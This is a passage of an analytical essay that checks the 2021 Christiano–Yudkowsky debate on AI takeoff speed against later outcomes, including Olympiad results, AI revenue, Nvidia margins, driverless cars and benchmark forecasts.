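| AI reaches Olympiad gold by 2025 (8% against at least 16%) | Both | Gold in July 2025 | Yudkowsky, by 1 bit |
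| AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 (4%) | Christiano | It did not, under his rule | Christiano, slightly |
| Spending on AI rises far above the 2021 level before transformative AI | Christiano | It has risen enormously | Christiano |
| The research that leads to transformative AI is in a crowded mainstream | Christiano | Progress has come mainly from large language models | Christiano, so far |
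| Nvidia's lead shrinks | Christiano | Its profit margins grew | Yudkowsky |
| Gradient descent without much general intelligence stops below an unintelligent human | Yudkowsky | He later said AI had arguably reached that level | Christiano |
| Regulators keep AI-driven cars off the road | Yudkowsky | Driverless taxis operate in several American cities | Christiano, slightly |
| Prototypes are far ahead of products | Yudkowsky | Companies have usually sold new models within months | Christiano, so far |
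| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | Neither has happened | Nobody yet |
| World output stays on trend until an abrupt end | Yudkowsky | It is on trend | Nobody yet |
| Useful AI comes years before AI that could take over | Christiano | Useful AI has come; the other has not | Christiano, in part |

Christiano comes out ahead in more rows of the table, but the rows aren't equally important, and the count depends on which ones were chosen. The last three rows matter most, and none of them is complete.

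Christiano was most confident that transformative AI would come from a crowded, mainstream field, and in Christiano and Yudkowsky he agreed that his view depended on this. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. He estimated that language modelling was then a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. In 2025 Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent more than $400 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres for AI.

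Yudkowsky's counterexample at the time was EfficientZero, the program that learned Atari games from very little play. The writer Gwern estimated that the best earlier version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do equally well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so he did not think he had to "defy or excuse" another fourfold gain. Yudkowsky replied that if large gains can happen in areas where few people have been working, the last step to AGI could happen in such an area too.

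Christiano said that a big application of AI that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. The biggest applications since then have come from language models, on which companies were already spending heavily. Reinforcement learning, the method behind EfficientZero, became central again when companies used it to train reasoning models, but large laboratories led that work. This does not rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, because the last step may still come from somewhere else.

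Christiano had expected competitors to reduce Nvidia's lead once buyers other than gamers cared about its chips, but Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, rose from about 65 per cent in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to about 75 per cent three years later. His argument about competition failed here, because Nvidia's profits grew even as the market for AI chips became one of the largest in the world.

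Yudkowsky said that the technology behind AGI would mostly be able to drive cars, but would not get them onto the roads unless it could also manipulate bureaucrats (Christiano and Yudkowsky). By the end of 2025, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week, with permits from ordinary regulators. Regulators can still stop a company, as California did in 2023 when it suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after an accident. But Waymo got around much of the problem by selling a worse version first, which is the pattern Christiano described. Its cars drive only in districts the company has prepared for.

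In the same log, Yudkowsky expected the AI that ends the world to be a research prototype, much more advanced than anything a company could sell. The Olympiad models were also research prototypes ahead of commercial products, but Google released a weaker version of its model within weeks. A gap of weeks or months is much smaller than he seems to have had in mind, though it could still matter if major improvements in AI begin to take only days.

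Another reader of the 2021 debate proposed a test based on a rumour that OpenAI's next model would not be much bigger than GPT-3. He thought a simple version of Christiano's view would predict that such a model would be disappointing, while his own view and probably Yudkowsky's would not. The test could not be carried out because the rumour was false. Outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4 at about 70 times GPT-3's.

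### How much time the four-year test has left

World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since the debate, apart from the rebound after the pandemic. Both men expected ordinary growth at this stage, so this growth is not evidence for either view.

Kokotajlo pointed out that Christiano's slow takeoff is hard to combine with human-level AI by 2030. The economy would have to double between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028, then double again during 2029. It grew by only about 3 per cent in 2025, so it would have to grow by 25 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028. If growth in 2026 is also ordinary, it would have to grow by 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Each year of normal growth is therefore a reason to expect either that powerful AI will arrive later or that takeoff will fail Christiano's test. One commenter offered to bet at two to one that the main predictions of "Takeoff Speeds"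 would turn out false, though he admitted that the smoothness of progress so far had mildly surprised him.

### What revenue can show

Christiano thought the growth of AI revenue was already evidence, and in 2023 he tried to calculate how much. On the slow view, AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year shortly before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they will earn less, but nobody had said how much less. He assumed that it could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. That range has six steps. Revenue of $1 billion has used up two of them, so the fast view keeps only two thirds of its probability, and the odds move towards slow takeoff by a factor of

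1 / (2/3) = 1.5.

At $100 billion it has used up four steps, and the factor is 3. Someone who started at even odds would then give slow takeoff a 75 per cent chance.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects a fast takeoff, objected that Christiano had invented this prediction for him. Byrnes believed that language models were not the kind of system that would become AGI, so his view of takeoff did not imply how much they would earn. Similarly, the conservation of energy does not determine how quickly a radioactive element decays, and nobody would mark the law down for making a vague forecast. He also thought it was obvious in advance that language models would earn their first billion dollars, since the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year and people had used bad machine translation since the 1990s.

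Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed has to include a claim about the AI systems that precede AGI. If those systems transform the world, he argued, takeoff is slow, whatever happens later. Someone who believes in fast takeoff must therefore expect the impact of those systems to level off, and Christiano asked what principle would allow that impact to reach $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion.

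Byrnes is right about the bottom of the range, since few people would have predicted a limit below $1 billion. But higher revenue would still test his view. He expected language models to level off while they were still mainly helping skilled people, not replacing them, and if he is wrong, the error should eventually be visible in revenue.

Christiano had guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and would reach $10 billion within two or three years. It grew much faster. A forum post, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), says that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 800 per cent in 2025 and then tripled in a single quarter, and it cites a report that the company was approaching $45 billion a year by early May. The post calls it stupid to expect revenue to keep tripling every quarter, which would mean growing about 80-fold in a year. The post isn't a strong source, but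 Christiano's guess would be too low even if its figures were far off.

Another commenter estimated that AI companies were then earning about 0.4 per cent of American output, or somewhat over $100 billion a year. On Christiano's assumptions, that level of revenue corresponds to the factor of 3. The same commenter thought Christiano had once expected AI revenue to exceed $10 trillion before any AI could easily take over the world, and had since lowered that figure. At the growth rates the commenter mentioned, revenue would reach $10 trillion in about four years if it tripled each year, or about two if it grew tenfold each year. The commenter expected revenue to pass $1 trillion in time, which is closer on a logarithmic scale to Christiano's old number than to Yudkowsky's.

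### Village idiots and Einstein

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the last few years had shown one of Yudkowsky's old charts to be completely wrong. The chart places a village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other on a scale of intelligence, with chimpanzees and mice far below. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he pointed out that this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won. He said AI had covered the distance in less than 7 per cent of its 75-year history, or about five years. It had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

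Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and used to work at MIRI, started a discussion of this reply on LessWrong. He had long considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky being badly wrong and had been waiting for him to admit it. A commenter asked what the evidence was, since the chart was meant to show how much room there is above Einstein. Shlegeris conceded that he had been careless. Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris had understood him correctly, and that his own mistake was about how long AI would take to get from one apparent level to the other.

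Yudkowsky still thinks there is a great deal of room above human intelligence, but he concedes that AI has crossed the human range more slowly than he expected. Shlegeris recalled that people at MIRI used to talk about AI going from almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Another participant in the exchange quoted Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, in which he defined "fast" as weeks or hours.

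The participants disagreed about whether takeoff had begun. One argued that it had not, because world output had not doubled, so there was little evidence yet about its speed. Another thought it had begun under conditions nobody had modelled, with systems that fell short of AGI but could already do things people once thought only AGI could do. A third replied that AI had not yet transformed the world, so if takeoff was under way, it was fast in Christiano's sense.

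Thane Ruthenis defended the chart. He argued that language models rise quickly to a roughly human level because they learn from human writing, then slow down because nobody has an equally large supply of writing by geniuses. He thought a system that learned in some other way might still go straight past Einstein. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, saw no slowdown in measures such as the time horizon, whose growth had if anything become steeper, and thought nearly everything was advancing fairly smoothly. Ruthenis replied that these measures compare one model with the next, whereas he meant the rise of a single model during its training, which is extremely fast and then stops.

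Another commenter suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that companies had made up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge. If so, the chart could be right about intelligence. A reply questioned whether intelligence exists separately from knowing how to solve particular problems, and said that each month of progress since about 2022 had been a little more evidence that it doesn't. Yudkowsky's forecast of a jump depends on intelligence being separate in this way, because gaining a core of general reasoning can only cause a jump if such a core exists.

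One participant in the discussion reread part of the 2021 debate and thought Christiano looked "mildly better" because he had predicted more investment, revenue and impact before AGI, and smoother progress in programming. The same reader thought Yudkowsky had done better on the Olympiad and Nvidia. A commenter in a different discussion that year reached the opposite verdict. He thought Christiano should be more surprised than Yudkowsky that models able to win Olympiad gold were widely available but still had fairly small economic effects.

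Both verdicts are reasonable because the first compares investment and revenue with their 2021 levels, while the second compares AI's economic effects with its abilities. Larsen complains in *Thomas Larsen’s Shortform* that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear terms with several definitions. These discussions are a good example, since people who agreed about every number could still have disagreed about whose forecasts were more accurate.

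### Forecasters outside the debate

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid a forecasting company to run a contest to predict how well AI would do on four tests. The next table compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
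| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did well on video and overestimated progress on altered images, but they greatly underestimated progress on MATH. The best MATH score was 6.9 per cent when they began, and they expected about 52 per cent by June 2025, a forecast Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model nearly reached that score three years early.

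The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in its 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Christiano's 8 per cent was therefore typical of the specialists. On a logarithmic score for this question, Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters by 2.8 bits, and Christiano beat them by 1.8. Across four questions about AI tests, including this one, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent.

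In a later study by the institute, most experts on biological risk thought AI would not match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. Tests soon showed that it already had. These groups were generally good at forecasting other things and consulted base rates, as the outside view recommends. Their record is a reason not to assume that a cautious forecast about AI is a safe one.

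Other forecasters overestimated progress. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 85 per cent on a well-known programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best score that August was about 75 per cent. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded the scenario's predictions, they found that progress on those they could measure had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that pace, the superhuman programmer that the scenario predicts for March 2027 would arrive about a year later, a few months before the median date Kokotajlo gave in early 2026.

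The components of the average differ widely. A critic pointed out that the 65 per cent came mostly from test scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in practice. The forecasters themselves estimated that revenue was at 80 per cent of the prediction, but that the speed-up AI gives to AI research was at only 17 per cent. That speed-up causes the takeoff in the scenario, so a shortfall there matters more than one in test scores. The estimate may soon be out of date, since METR assessed Anthropic in October and found a faster pace, attributing much of it to AI.

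Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario in 2021 that described each year up to 2026. In it, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. AI propaganda also has a large role in the scenario, though Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

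### Wrong about speed, or about continuity

A forecaster can be badly wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that it improves without sudden jumps. The next table separates errors about speed from errors about jumps.

| Forecast | Error about speed | Sign of a jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad gold | Both men expected it later | Weak; AI was one point short a year earlier |
| MATH scores | About three years too slow | Some, but far below ten years |
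| AI revenue (Christiano, 2023) | Too slow | None; growth was fast throughout |
| *AI 2027* | Too fast by about a third | None so far |
| From village idiot to Einstein | Yudkowsky expected it sooner | Evidence against one in this range |

Progress on the MATH benchmark comes closest to a discontinuity. But about a third of Minerva's score of 50.3 per cent came from attempting each problem many times and choosing the most common answer. With a single attempt at each problem, it scored 33.6 per cent. Even if we treat the forecast as the old trend, Minerva's result was only three years ahead of it, and AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend.

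The errors about speed also go in both directions. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while *AI 2027*, like Yudkowsky in 2008, predicted faster progress than occurred. Simply making a forecast more aggressive therefore won't reliably correct it.

Fewer of the errors concern continuity, and those mostly support Christiano's view. But Yudkowsky's main prediction is about a period when AI does most AI research, and no forecast in the table covers such a period.

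Neither approach predicted how uneven AI's abilities would be. A model can write proofs as well as the best school students in the world, but Epoch's staff judge that its successors still can't do their jobs. A theory-first forecaster who thought mathematical proof required a core of general reasoning should have expected a system with that core to be transformative almost at once. A trend-first forecaster who expected people to pay for each improvement should have expected general systems this capable to have a visible effect on world output. One commenter remarked that if somebody in 2021 had known that Yudkowsky would win the bet, and that anyone could use the kind of model that won it, they would have expected the four-year test to be over or nearly over by now.
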